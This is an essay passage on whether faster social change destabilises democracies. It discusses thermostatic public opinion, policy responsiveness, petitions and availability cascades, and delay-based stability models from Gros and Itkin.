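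If this is happening, the third premise is becoming less true, because delays shorten as power moves to the executive. Passing moods would also influence policy more easily. A democracy could avoid the instability caused by long delays but lose the deliberation that the delays were meant to protect.

The evidence for a general shift in power is weak. Zielonka says that parliaments and courts are both losing influence, whereas Van Kersbergen says that courts and executives are the likely winners. Executives also gained power through world wars and the growth of the welfare state, so their strength today does not by itself show that faster social change is responsible. A better test would be whether executives have gained the most power over the issues that change fastest.

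### The dilemma and the missing measurements

Van Kersbergen's dilemma is that governments must either bypass democratic procedure or solve problems too late, and it applies to ordinary problems as well as emergencies. He expects either choice to make people more disillusioned with democracy. In his account, faster change also means governments must make more decisions, with less time for each. They cope by passing decisions to agencies, courts, private bodies and international organisations, which voters find harder to hold to account.

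New Zealand's gun laws only partly fit the dilemma. The public had about two days to comment on the ban, so speed did limit consultation. But an elected parliament still voted on it, almost unanimously, and then spent nine months on the more complicated registration law. Governments can often choose something between bypassing procedure and following all of it at the usual pace.

Van Kersbergen acknowledges that the theory behind the dilemma also has a problem. In Rosa's account, faster technology, faster social change and a faster pace of life all drive each other, and none comes first. Critics complain that this lacks causal and empirical precision. For example, if people changed jobs more often in a country where technology had stood still, a supporter could attribute the change to the pace of life. Van Kersbergen proposes to treat technology as the main driver and to build a measure of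 all three kinds of acceleration for eight democracies from 2000 to 2024. He says no existing dataset covers them.

His project, SLOMODEMO, is also meant to track how quickly those countries change their laws on work, education, the internet and artificial intelligence. He predicts that faster social change will make laws go out of date sooner and lead governments to amend them more often and more quickly. Such a result would challenge the view that legislatures are simply too slow. But frequent amendments could also mean that governments keep repairing laws they passed in a hurry, so the plan is to classify each change by its purpose.

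The available records are mixed. In Germany, the lower house of parliament became considerably faster at its part of lawmaking in the decades after 1990, but the federal government did not speed up and the upper house slowed the process moderately. In Denmark, the law grew from about 7 million words in 1989 to more than 21 million in 2021, according to a column from the University of Southern Denmark. This growth shows that Danish politicians have been active, but not how long each law took. Even records of how long bills take usually start with the bill, so they miss part of the delay in Gros's argument, which starts when voters change their minds.

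## How voters and governments react to each other

The argument's fourth premise is that voters and governments react strongly to each other. Political scientists use the term "policy responsiveness" for the degree to which government decisions follow changes in public opinion. In the other direction, "thermostatic opinion" is the public's tendency to want less of a policy when it gets more of it, and more when it gets less.

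### The public as a thermostat

A household thermostat calls for heat when the room is colder than its setting and stops calling when the room is warm enough. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed that voters do much the same with public spending. In his model,

R = P* − P,

where P* is the level of spending the public prefers, P is the actual level, and R is the public's demand for more. If the public prefers to spend 100 on defence and the government spends 90, R is +10. If the government then raises spending to 105, R falls to −5, and the public wants a cut.

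The preferred level stays at 100 throughout this example, so a poll can swing from "spend more" to "spend less" without anybody changing their mind about the right amount. Pollsters almost always ask whether the government is doing too much or too little, which measures R, and very rarely ask about P*. If a government changes policy quickly, opinion can look volatile in polls even though the preferred level is steady.

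Wlezien tested the model on American surveys from 1977 to 1991. He measured net support for spending on something as the percentage of people who thought the government spent too little on it minus the percentage who thought it spent too much. He compared changes in net support with changes in the money Congress had approved. When funding for defence rose by 1% after inflation, net support for more defence spending fell by 2.7 points, allowing for changes in how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union. If neither funding nor feelings about the Soviet Union had changed, net support would have risen by about 11.5 points a year. Defence funding therefore had to grow by about 4.3% a year (11.5 divided by 2.7) to keep net support steady.

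People reacted much less to social spending. A 1% rise in total funding for cities, education, the environment, health and welfare lowered net support by 0.18 points. People also seemed to notice the total more than the budgets of particular programmes, though welfare may be an exception. The defence result rests on only 15 yearly observations, but it changed little when Wlezien left out 1981 and 1982, the years when funding grew fastest.

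Most of the public's reaction to a new defence budget was already visible in polls taken in December, soon after Congress had made its decisions. People responded to the decision, and Wlezien found no separate response when the government spent the money. This early reaction considerably shortens the delay in the feedback loop between voters and government.

Voters' reaction to a decision depends on their hearing about it. The Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022) reports Wlezien and Stuart Soroka's finding that television and newspapers give people a good idea of which way policy is heading, and that the public as a whole responds, not just the best informed. But voters can judge some policies only by their results. A patient who has waited a year for an operation is unlikely to be satisfied by news that the health budget has gone up.

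A newer American study, *What moves (spending) mood?* (Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin, 2025), covers four kinds of social spending from 1976 to 2019. It found that an extra $100 billion of total social spending, in 2012 dollars, lowered net support by about two points in the first year. Having a Democratic president lowered it by another three points, regardless of the budget. Opinion on education spending hardly responded to either. Wlezien's 1995 study had found no effect of the president's party. If the effect is new, some voters now react to who is in power as well as to what the government does, and they can do so as soon as a president takes office.

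Recent opinion on immigration fits the thermostat well. Gallup (2026) reports that 55% of Americans wanted less immigration in June 2024, up from 41% a year earlier. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and began strict enforcement. The figure fell to 30% by June 2025 and was 29% in June 2026. Among Republicans, it fell from 88% to 48% in two years. Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong* suggests that some Republicans may have softened their position because they felt the government was dealing with the problem.

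A fall of 25 points in a year is very fast for an opinion about policy. Many of the people whose answers changed may have wanted the same amount of immigration as before, but thought that the actual level had come down to it. One case is not enough to tell whether people were reacting to policy, to the change of president, or to what politicians were saying.

### Whether policy follows

A feedback loop also requires governments to respond to voters. *Degrees of democracy* (Soroka and Wlezien, 2004) uses spending and opinion data from the United States, Britain and Canada to examine both directions. Soroka and Wlezien expected voters to respond to spending in the same financial year, but changes in spending to follow the previous year's opinion, because governments make most of their budget decisions the year before. So if voters demand better roads this year, the effect should appear in next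 year's budget at the earliest.

In Britain, an extra £1 billion for defence (in 1987 prices) was associated with a fall of about 15 points in net support for more defence spending. For the same increase in education or health spending, the falls were about 6 and 4 points. In the United States, an extra $10 billion for defence (in 1996 prices) was associated with a fall of about 2 points. The British figures look much larger partly because £1 billion was a far bigger share of Britain's budget.

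In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), Soroka and Wlezien extended the work to 19 policy areas across the three countries. They found evidence that voters adjust to policy and that governments adjust to voters, but how strongly they do so depends on the country and the issue. Both reactions tend to be stronger on issues that people care about. Federal systems make it harder for voters to react, because several governments may be changing the same policy at once. Soroka (2017) stresses that the public does not respond to spending in every country or every policy area.

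A one-year lag is much shorter than a parliamentary term, so governments adjust their budgets without waiting for elections. But budgets are a favourable case for a quick response, because governments set them every year whether or not anybody demands a change. No yearly schedule makes governments consider a new law on social media when voters want one.

It is also hard to prove that opinion causes the changes. If a neighbouring country invades another, voters and ministers may both decide that the army needs more money, and the ministers might have raised spending even without polls. Two American field experiments tested this by giving politicians information about opinion. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent the local results to a random half of state legislators, who became more likely to vote as their constituents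 wished. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter later offered 2,346 legislators an online guide to their constituents' views. Only 11% looked at it, and those who did were no better at judging what their voters wanted.

Governments may also respond to some voters more than others. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes and concluded that average citizens had almost no independent influence after accounting for the preferences of affluent people and organised interests. Critics replied that affluent and middle-income Americans usually agree, which makes it hard to separate their influence statistically. One reanalysis found that when the two groups disagreed, the affluent got their way only slightly more often than middle-income Americans.

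If Gilens and Page are right, governments and affluent voters could still react to each other in a feedback loop, but it would be wrong to use the average voter's opinion to predict what governments do. Their finding is stronger evidence against the idea that politicians give the public whatever it demands than against the existence of a loop.

### Support for democracy itself

Christopher Claassen, a political scientist, asked whether people react thermostatically to democracy too, supporting it more when they have less of it. *In the Mood for Democracy?* (2020, corrected in 2023) combined surveys from more than 100 countries, covering up to 30 years, into yearly estimates of support for democracy, and compared these with expert ratings of how democratic each country was.

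When a country's democracy rating rose by one standard deviation, public support for democracy fell by about 0.06 standard deviations immediately and by about 0.09 in total over the next few years. A correction fixed two errors in the survey data and barely changed the result. Support fell when protection for individual rights and checks on the executive grew stronger, but not when elections became freer. In Venezuela, support for democracy rose as Hugo Chávez dismantled democratic institutions. Such a reaction would help protect democracy, because a leader who attacked it would make the public value it more.

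Tai, Hu and Solt (2022), in *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty*, dispute the finding. Researchers can't observe a country's support for democracy directly, so they estimate it from surveys that ask different questions in different years. Claassen's analysis treated these estimates as exact. If a country's estimated support falls from 0.2 one year to 0.1 the next, but the true figure in each year could easily be 0.3 higher or lower, the apparent fall might be entirely due to error.

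Tai and colleagues repeated the analysis using the whole range of plausible values for each country and year. The thermostatic effect was no longer distinguishable from zero, even when they added about a third more survey data. *Revisiting the Evidence on Thermostatic Response to Democratic Change* (Hu, Tai and Solt, 2024) then tested different ways of classifying people's answers and handling missing ones. None of the 16 reasonable combinations produced a statistically significant fall in support after democracy increased, and 11 showed support rising within three decades.

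These results leave little reason to believe in the thermostatic effect, although noisy data could hide one as small as 0.06 standard deviations. Even Claassen's own figures are too small to suggest violent swings. Americas Quarterly (2026) reports that 65% of Latin Americans now prefer democracy to any other form of government, six points more than in 2023, and that support rose in nearly every country in the region. To tell whether this recovery reflects the thermostat, researchers would have to check whether support rose most where democracy had weakened.

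### Politicians and online attention

Annual polls about spending move far more slowly than a social-media cascade. Cascades can affect the feedback between voters and governments only if politicians respond to what people are discussing online or the discussion changes how people vote.

In *Who Leads? Who Follows?* (2019), Pablo Barberá and colleagues sorted tweets from American legislators and the public in 2013 and 2014 into topics. They then tested whether one group's attention to a topic predicted another group's attention to it on later days. Legislators were more likely to follow the public than to lead it, even after the researchers allowed for the influence of the news media. Legislators also followed their own supporters more closely than the public at large.

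That describes a platform that has since changed its feed, its owner and many of its users. Later research in Europe has also found politicians reacting to online activity. *Social Media and Political Agenda Setting* (Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues, 2022) compared newspaper articles in Switzerland with tweets by politicians and parties, and found that each influenced the other. *How Politicians Learn from Citizens' Feedback* (Nikolas Schöll, Aina Gallego and Gaël Le Mens, 2024) analysed 1.5 million tweets by Spanish members of parliament. Female politicians got more likes and retweets when they wrote about gender, and this feedback was part of why they wrote about it more.

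Politicians who follow this feedback may be responding to a small and unrepresentative group. Rau and Simon (2022), in *Digital Turbulence*, point out that only some online news readers comment on or share the news, that people with extreme views do so more, and that moderates tend to stay out of political discussions. A minister who reads five hundred furious replies may think the country has turned against a policy most voters haven't heard of, and the government would then be reacting to a change in public opinion that had not happened.

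However, these studies measured what politicians talked about. A member of parliament can tweet about dangerous dogs within minutes and never vote on them. Rau and Simon argue that online mobilisation often causes political turbulence but seldom lasts, although some movements, including Black Lives Matter and the German party AfD, have established themselves with its help. The evidence that online attention changes what politicians say is much stronger than the evidence that it changes policy.

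### From a petition to a debate

The British parliament's petitions website links online cascades to a slow institution through fixed signature thresholds. The government responds to any petition that gets 10,000 signatures, and parliament considers those that get 100,000 for debate. People can find a petition through a friend's post and sign it in a minute or two.

Very few petitions get that far. *Rapid Rise and Decay in Petition Signing* (2017), by Taha Yasseri, Scott Hale and Helen Margetts, tracked about 20,000 petitions on an earlier version of the site with the same thresholds. Fewer than 1% reached 10,000 signatures, and only 0.1%, or about 20 petitions, reached 100,000. Most of the growth came early, and after ten hours existing signatures were only a thousandth as effective at attracting new ones as they had been at the start. A petition's fate was practically settled after a day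 or two, although it could stay open for months.

The most popular petition in the site's history shows how weak the link between signatures and policy can be. It asked the government to cancel Brexit by revoking its Article 50 notice that Britain was leaving the European Union. It passed one million signatures on 21 March 2019 and five million on 24 March. The government replied on 26 March that it would not revoke the notice. Six million people had signed by the time members of parliament debated the petition on 1 April, but Britain left the EU in January 2020.

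Parliament responded quickly, debating the petition only 11 days after it reached a million signatures. But such debates cannot change the law, and the government had reasons to refuse. Over 17 million people had voted to leave in 2016, and only people who agree with a petition sign it. The six million signatures strongly suggested that some opponents of Brexit were very determined, but they provided little evidence that the country had changed its mind.

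A petition to tax sugary drinks, backed by the chef Jamie Oliver, was more successful. It attracted more than 150,000 signatures in 2015. The government initially said it had no plans for such a tax, and parliament debated the petition that November. In March 2016, the government announced a levy on soft drinks, which began in April 2018. Health organisations had also been campaigning for a tax, so the decision can't be attributed to the petition alone. Even in this favourable case, about two and a half years passed between the signatures and the tax.

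Thresholds like these make the government less sensitive to cascades. They filter out more than 99% of petitions, and a petition that passes them gets a reply or a debate but no promise of a new policy.

### When repetition makes law

Cascades may have more influence when they persuade people that they are in danger. Timur Kuran, who described preference falsification, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed this idea in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. In an availability cascade, each person who voices a fear makes the danger come to mind more easily for others, who then voice the fear too. The news media report the growing alarm and strengthen it. People who doubt the danger may keep quiet to avoid seeming callous towards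 the victims.

One of Kuran and Sunstein's main examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, where a chemical company had buried thousands of tons of waste in the 1940s and early 1950s. Developers later built houses nearby, and the city built a school on the site. In the late 1970s, residents complained that chemicals were seeping into their basements, and linked the chemicals to miscarriages and illness. In August 1978, the state declared an emergency and advised pregnant women and small children to leave. Lois Gibbs, a local mother, organised her neighbours, and the story became national news.

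In May 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency released a study reporting chromosome damage in about a third of 36 residents. Other scientists criticised it for lacking a proper comparison group, but within days President Carter declared a second emergency, which allowed hundreds more families to leave. That December, Congress created Superfund, a national programme for cleaning up toxic waste. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the evidence of harm did not justify the level of fear, and that the resulting law diverted money from greater health risks. In 1987, the agency's own staff ranked old waste sites well below several other environmental problems that received less attention.

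There are good objections to this account. The chemicals were real, and nobody in 1978 could have told the residents that their homes were safe. *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health* (Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti, 2011) also suggests that such sites can do harm. It found that babies whose mothers lived within two kilometres of a site before its clean-up had a 20–25% higher risk of birth defects. This makes Superfund look less like a product of panic, though it does not show how dangerous Love Canal was.

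The law was not especially hasty either. Congress passed it 28 months after the first emergency, while New Zealand's gun ban took four weeks. Campaigners and reporters kept Love Canal in the news for over two years, so this cascade lasted far longer than a tweet does. The theory of availability cascades also shares a weakness with threshold models of protest, which is that it is easy to apply afterwards. An analyst who thinks the public overreacted can always say that repetition misled it. Kuran and Sunstein themselves accept that a cascade can be useful when it draws attention to a neglected danger.

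Love Canal supports the premise that a frightened public can make a government act. But it is poor evidence of a feedback loop in which opinion and policy swing back and forth, because Congress has never abolished Superfund, even though public alarm faded.

### Strong and weak links

The best evidence for the fourth premise comes from prominent issues such as defence. On these issues, voters clearly react to what the government does, and governments adjust their budgets to opinion, typically within about a year. On less visible issues, either reaction can be weak or missing. The evidence that online attention changes policy is even weaker. Politicians talk about what their followers are discussing, but most petitions fail, including the largest.

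The strong links are therefore mostly slower than the cascades that worry people, and the fast links mostly change what politicians say. A strong reaction is also not dangerous in itself. Voters who ask for less of a policy once they have had enough can keep it steady, much as a thermostat usually keeps a room at a steady temperature, as long as the response does not come too late.

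## When delay makes a feedback loop unstable

The argument's fifth premise is that a feedback loop with a long delay and a strong reaction is unstable. For simple loops, a short calculation gives the delay at which the loop becomes unstable.

### How late is too late

Suppose a shower's water is 10°C too cold and takes five seconds to travel from the tap to the bather. For every degree of cold he feels, a patient bather turns the tap fast enough to warm the water by 0.2 degrees a second, so the water at the tap starts to warm by 2 degrees a second. Ten seconds after he first touches the tap, the water reaching him is the right temperature. But he has been turning the tap towards hot the whole time, so the hottest water is still in the pipe, and five seconds later the shower is 5 degrees too hot. He turns the tap back, overshoots by less this time, and soon has comfortable water.

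An impatient bather reacts two and a half times as strongly. His water reaches the right temperature after seven seconds, but five seconds later it is 20 degrees too hot. His next overshoot is worse, and the water keeps swinging between scalding and freezing.

If x(t) is how far the water is from the right temperature at time t, both bathers follow the equation

x′(t) = −k·x(t − T).

Here x′(t) is how fast the temperature is changing, T is the delay, and k is the strength of the reaction. The minus sign means the bather adjusts the temperature in the opposite direction to the error he feels. The water settles only if kT is below π/2, or about 1.57. The patient bather has a kT of 0.2 × 5 = 1, and the impatient one has a kT of 2.5.

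The limit of π/2 is the value of kT at which a swing neither grows nor shrinks. Suppose the temperature follows a regular wave, x(t) = cos(ωt), where ω sets how quickly it swings. Its rate of change is −ω sin(ωt), which must equal −k cos(ωt − ωT) to satisfy the equation. The two match if the delay is a quarter of a cycle, so that ωT = π/2, and if k = ω. Together these give kT = π/2. The water is then warming fastest when it reaches the right temperature, so it overshoots by as much as it had fallen short.

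With a delay of four years, a reaction of k = 1/3 per year gives a kT of 1.33, so the loop is stable. A disturbance would cause swings lasting about 17 years, each about 61% as large as the one before. The loop becomes unstable if the reaction rises to k = 1 per year, which gives a kT of 4. The swings would then last about 13 years, and each would be about nine times as large as the last. At this stronger reaction, the loop would be stable only if the delay were under 19 months.

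Some disturbances also fade without any correction. Bernard and Crauste (2014), in *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay*, give a rule for this case that goes back to the mathematician Hayes. If the disturbance fades on its own at least as strongly as the delayed reaction pushes against it, the loop is stable however long the delay is. A delay can therefore destabilise the loop only when the reaction is stronger than the natural fading.

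Galante, Ravazzi and colleagues (2022), in *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic*, derived the shower equation for a government that tightens or relaxes COVID-19 restrictions according to how many people were catching the virus some days earlier. In their model, k is one divided by the average time a person stays infectious, which they put at eight days. Restrictions and infections would swing ever more widely if testing, deciding and enforcing took longer than 8 × π/2, or about 12.6 days, in total. The calculation assumes that the number of people who can still catch the virus hardly changes. Epidemiologists can measure the quantities in it, but nobody has measured k for a democracy.

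### Two linked equations

Gros (2017), in *Entrenched time delays versus accelerating opinion dynamics*, describes a democracy with two quantities that change over time. D is the state of the democracy and V is the strength of voters' democratic values. He scales both so that their resting level is 1, and measures time in years. The equation for institutions is

T_D · D′(t) = V(t − T) − D(t),

and the equation for voters is

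T_V · V′(t) = σ(D(t)) − V(t), where σ(D) = 2 / (1 + exp(β(D − 1))).

In the model, institutions (D) move towards where voters' values (V) were T years ago. Gros sets this delay at four years, partly because voters have to wait for elections. T_D, also four years, sets how quickly institutions adapt once they start. If voters' values changed permanently, institutions would do nothing for four years and then close about 63% of the gap in the next four.

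In the equation for voters, V moves towards σ(D), how much democracy people want given how much they have. Gros sets T_V, the time values take to adjust, at 15 years. σ falls as D rises, so this is a form of thermostatic opinion, and the sensitivity β sets how steeply σ falls. If D rises 20% above its resting level, σ drops from 1 to 0.54 when β is 5, and to 0.04 when β is 20.

Near the resting level, σ falls by β/2 for each unit that D rises, and V follows at a rate of β/(2T_V) per year. Gros therefore takes 2T_V/β as the time scale of opinion. With T_V at 15 years and β at 20, this is 1.5 years. The model has no separate setting for how fast voters hear about things, so if T_V stays fixed, opinion becomes faster only if voters become more sensitive.

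Gros interprets β as a measure of how strictly a society enforces political correctness, by which he means its intolerance of departures from mainstream values. The mathematics does not require that interpretation, and a high β could equally describe voters who lose interest in democracy as soon as they have slightly more of it than usual.

### Cycles and slow recovery

Gros simulated the two equations with different values of the sensitivity β, starting with D at about 0.8 and V at about 0.9. With a β of 5, D and V returned to their resting levels over about two decades. With a β of 10, they took far longer to return. With a β of 20, they never settled and kept repeating a cycle of about 24.5 years.

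The change happens at a β of about 11.4, where a swing returns at exactly its original size after one trip round the loop. Suppose V rises and falls by 0.1 over a 24.5-year cycle. Institutions adjust too slowly to match this fully, so D swings by only about 0.07. Voters' demand for democracy swings 5.7 times as much as D (half of β), or by about 0.4. Because values follow demand slowly, they move by only a quarter of that amount, which brings V's swing back to 0.1. The swing would shrink with each trip if β were lower and grow if β were higher.

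Mathematicians call this kind of change a Hopf bifurcation. A system that used to return to rest starts to cycle indefinitely, and the swings grow smoothly from zero as the system moves past the threshold. The swings in the shower equation can grow without limit, but those in Gros's model cannot, because σ always stays between 0 and 2. At a β of 20, D and V are on average 0.24 away from their resting point. Quadrupling β to 80 raises that average only to 0.27.

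A democracy can also be in trouble before it reaches the threshold, because it recovers from shocks more slowly as it gets closer. At a β of 7.5, well inside the stable range, a disturbance takes about 30 years to shrink to 37% of its original size. In another simulation, Gros kept β at 5 for ten years, raised it to 10 for twenty years and then to 20. The system was still recovering from its starting position when the last increase pushed it into a permanent cycle.

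He points out that this makes it hard to tell whether a country is close to the threshold or has already crossed it. Even several decades of good data would cover only one or two cycles, and wars and recessions would disturb them. The prediction is therefore hard to test and even harder to use as a warning.

The length of the cycle is also a problem for people who cite the model to explain chaotic politics. The model's cycles are smooth, and each one spans about six four-year parliamentary terms, so they don't describe a government that reverses its policy three times in a month. They also don't fit the word "erratic", which EPJ used in its publicity for the paper to describe the politics that instabilities lead to.

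### Why the shape of the delay matters

In the simulations above, opinion reaches institutions exactly four years late. In practice, a minister might respond to a bad poll the next day, while an election defeat might influence a party for a decade. Gros therefore also considered delays that vary around the same average. In the flat version, institutions respond to the unweighted average of V over the past eight years. In the exponential version, opinion counts steadily less the older it is. About 22% of the weight falls on opinion less than a year old, and about 14% on opinion more than eight years old.

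For exponential delays, the critical sensitivity is

β = 2(T_D + T_V)/T × [1 + T(T_D + T_V + T)/(T_D·T_V)].

With an average delay of four years, the critical sensitivity is 9.5 × 2.53, or 24.1. The corresponding time scale of opinion, 2T_V/β, is 30/24.1 = 1.25 years, or about 15 months. With an average delay of one year, the critical sensitivity is 38 × 1.33, or 50.7, and the time scale is about 7 months. These two time scales are the ends of the 7-to-15-month range in which Gros says instabilities may develop.

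His equations give quite different results for the other shapes:

| Shape of the delay | Critical β, four-year average | Opinion time scale at the threshold | Critical β, one-year average | Opinion time scale at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 11.4 | 32 months | 40.0 | 9 months |
| Flat | 13.7 | 26 months | 42.0 | 9 months |
| Exponential | 24.1 | 15 months | 50.7 | 7 months |

A fixed four-year delay makes the loop unstable once the time scale of opinion falls below 32 months, about twice the figure for exponential delays with the same average. So how the delays are distributed can matter as much as their average length. If opinion has a time scale of two years and takes four years on average to reach institutions, a country would be unstable with fixed or flat delays but stable with exponential ones. Gros based his range on exponential delays, which are the least favourable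 to his argument.

Bernard and Crauste proved that if a loop with a single equation is stable with a fixed delay, it is also stable with any spread-out delay that has the same average, provided that very long delays are rare enough. This is probably because a spread-out delay mixes opinions from different parts of the cycle, which partly cancel out. Gros's full model has two equations, so the proof does not directly cover it, but his figures follow the same pattern. If institutions adjusted immediately once the delay was over, exponential delays could not make his loop unstable. Galante and colleagues found the same for COVID-19 restrictions, where fixed delays of more than 12.6 days could cause instability but exponential delays never did.

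Real political delays probably fit none of these shapes exactly. If the only delay were the wait for an election every four years, it would be spread evenly between zero and four years, with an average of two. Gros's equations would then give a critical β of about 23 and a time scale of about 16 months, close to the upper end of his range. This still assumes that institutions take another four years to adapt after the delay, so they lag behind opinion by six years on average. Governments make some decisions much faster, and often adjust their budgets to opinion within about a year. If the delay and the adaptation each took a year, the exponential version would become unstable only once the time scale of opinion fell to about 5 months.

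### How institutions average out fast swings

The slow adjustment of institutions also protects them from brief changes of mood. Suppose V swings up and down by one unit in a regular wave, and P is the length of each cycle in years. D then swings by some smaller amount A. The equation for institutions can be rearranged as D(t) + T_D·D′(t) = V(t − T). The two terms on the left are waves of size A and 2πT_D·A/P, a quarter of a cycle apart, so they combine like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle. Therefore A² + (2πT_D·A/P)² = 1, and

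A = 1/√(1 + (2πT_D/P)²).

With a T_D of four years, institutions pass on about 37% of a swing that takes ten years, 4% of one that takes a year, and 0.08% of one that takes a week. A fixed delay makes the swing arrive later without changing its size. An exponential delay averages opinion a second time, which reduces the ten-year swing from 37% to 14%. β would have to be about 13 million for a one-week swing to return at full size after a trip round the loop.

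This is a problem for anyone who uses the model to argue that viral posts endanger democracies. A rumour that makes voters furious on Monday but is forgotten by Friday has almost no effect on D, whereas Gros's argument depends on changes that last for years.

The effect of faster opinion also depends on how it speeds up. Gros keeps T_V at 15 years and raises β. The alternative is to keep β at 20 and shorten T_V, so that values themselves adjust faster. With exponential four-year delays, the loop is then stable when T_V is 15 years, unstable when it is four, and stable again when it is one, because the critical β has risen to 25. In this case, opinion that changes much faster than institutions is safer than opinion that changes at about the same pace, so a bigger mismatch between opinion and government is not always more dangerous. With a fixed four-year delay there is no such recovery, and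 the critical β falls from 11.4 to about 4.3 as T_V drops from 15 years to one.

There are two good replies to the point about averaging. The first is that a cascade can leave a lasting change, even if the excitement is over in a week. If a leaked recording permanently destroyed trust in a government, institutions would eventually respond to the full loss of trust, because averaging cancels out only changes that reverse themselves.

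Elections also fit poorly with the model's smooth adjustment, because they record opinion on one day and then fix the result for years. If a false story moved 3% of voters for a single week, and that week included polling day, the whole 3% would count. A model with real election dates could therefore allow fast swings in opinion to affect results. But the timing would be largely a matter of luck, so such swings would act more like random shocks than like the regular cycle that Gros describes.

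### The survey behind the 15 years

Gros takes T_V from survey results that political scientists dispute. *The Democratic Disconnect* (Foa and Mounk, 2016) reported how essential people thought it was to live in a democracy, on a scale from 1 to 10. Among Americans born before the Second World War, 72% chose 10, compared with about 30% of those born since 1980. Gros treats the answers as a simple yes or no, although someone who chooses 9 is unlikely to think democracy is inessential. He says the decline translates into a decay time of about 15 to 20 years.

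The conversion is puzzling. If support fell exponentially from 72% among people born in 1930 to 30% among those born in 1980, the decay time would be 50/ln(72/30), or about 57 years. The survey also compared people of different ages at roughly the same time, so it did not measure how quickly anyone's values faded.

Foa and Mounk argued that the gap is generational and that young people will not simply grow out of it. In 1995, 16% of Americans born in the 1970s called democracy a bad system for their country, and the share in that generation later rose to 20%. They also found more openness to authoritarian rule. One American in sixteen thought it would be good for the army to rule in 1995, compared with one in six in their latest figures.

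The political scientist Erik Voeten wrote one of the three critiques in Journal of Democracy's *Online Exchange on "Democratic Deconsolidation"* (2017). He objected that pollsters had not repeated the question about democracy's importance often enough to reveal a trend, so he used questions they had repeated since the mid-1990s. These asked whether democracy, army rule, rule by experts and rule by a strong leader were good ways to govern. In established democracies, the average answers had barely changed in two decades. Young people were slightly less keen on democracy than their elders, but mostly no less keen than young people had been in the 1990s.

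Voeten found an exception in the United States, where people under 35 had become less favourable to democracy by 2011, but that result came from one survey, in which only 19 people in that age group said army rule would be very good. He also found that older Americans had lost more confidence in Congress than younger ones. Foa and Mounk published a reply to the critiques.

Later research supports them on the American case. Claassen and Magalhães, in *Public Support for Democracy in the United States Has Declined Generationally*, analysed 12 national surveys from 1995 to 2019 and concluded that the age gap is largely due to a long-term decline between generations. A generational decline in one country is still a weak basis for T_V. Support can fall as younger people replace older ones, even if no individual's values fade.

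Gros's use of the long decline in democratic values also creates a tension within the model. He uses the decline to set the speed of V, but he measures D and V relative to their resting levels and says that this already accounts for the decline. That removes it from the movements the model is meant to explain.

An error in T_V would shift the result but not overturn it. With exponential four-year delays, raising T_V from 15 years to 57 would move the threshold from 15 months to about 21 months, and lowering T_V to five years would move it to about 7 months. Replacing the exponential delay with a fixed one makes a bigger difference than raising T_V to 57 years.

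### What D, V and β stand for

The bigger uncertainty is β, which Gros varies freely and does not estimate. He suggests using standard national indicators of democracy and values for D and V, but these would have to be on scales where a 20% rise means something definite. His examples of the mismatch are the French movement En Marche, which went from nothing to the centre of politics in about a year, and the Brexit vote, which Britain expected to need three or more years to carry out. But a voter could support a new party, or want to leave the European Union, without wanting more or less democracy.

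The most relevant measurements suggest a low sensitivity. In the full model with a fixed delay, no delay can cause instability if β is below 2, so instability requires V to react more than one for one to a change in D. Claassen estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in democracy lowers support for it by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and later work questioned whether there was any effect. These figures do not give a value for β, because Gros's units are not standard deviations, but they make a value of 11 or 24 hard to believe for democracy as a whole. Defence spending would be a better test case, since voters react to it strongly and researchers can measure both sides of the loop.

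The model also contains no cascades and no social-media platforms. V is a single number for the whole electorate and changes only in response to D and its own current level, so the model does not represent people persuading, copying or misleading one another. Gros assumes that better communication has raised β by making society less tolerant of deviations, but the equations have no term for the speed at which rumours spread.

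Opinion can also swing without a slow government. In the standard voter model, people repeatedly copy the opinion of somebody chosen at random. *Spontaneous Opinion Swings in the Voter Model with Latency* (2023) adds a rule that anybody who changes opinion must wait a fixed time before changing again. This rule alone makes average opinion swing regularly, and the paper suggests American swing states as a real example. The swings depend on everyone having the same waiting time; similarly, fixed delays are the most destabilising in Gros's model. Regular swings in a country's election results would not by themselves show that a delay in government caused them.

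Gros's model can represent a democracy whose fortunes rise and fall indefinitely, but he says it does not describe a transition to a non-democratic regime. He defines a democracy as a system in which D responds to V, so the equation for institutions holds only while the government keeps following voters, however late. It would no longer apply if a president cancelled elections and ignored public opinion.

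### A model of delayed repression

A more recent model applies the mathematics of delay to punishment. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, considers a population in which a proportion x behave radically. They benefit from doing so, but an institution punishes them according to how many radicals there were some time earlier. The equation is

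x′(t) = x(t)(1 − x(t))[a − C·p(x(t − Δ))],

where a is the advantage of being a radical, C is the cost of punishment, p is the chance of being punished, and Δ is the delay. When few people are radical, punishment is unlikely and more people join in. By the time the institution cracks down, the radicals may already be retreating, so it relaxes just as they start to return.

Close to the balance point, this reduces to the shower equation, with the same limit of π/2. Itkin proved that the swings just beyond the limit start small and stay bounded, as they do in Gros's model. With one set of values, the critical delay was 0.47 units of time. This delay gets shorter if the institution switches more abruptly between tolerance and punishment.

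Itkin then simulated 240 agents in a network, with 50 runs for each setting. Some agents ignored the institution, some reacted only to the latest alarm signal, and some learned from past punishments. A run counted as a "runaway" if more than 40% of agents were radical at some point in its second half. The agents that ignored the institution never produced a runaway. Those that reacted to the latest signal were completely stable without a delay, but with a delay of eight steps, 96% of their runs became runaways. For learning agents, the share was 32% with a delay of eight steps and 66% with a delay of 20.

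The label "runaway" makes the outcome sound worse than it was, because even in these runs the average share of radicals in the second half never exceeded 30%. The runaway rate also depends on the threshold used. For agents that reacted to the latest signal, with a delay of 20 steps, the rate was 100% if a runaway meant more than 30% radicals and 64% if it meant more than 50%.

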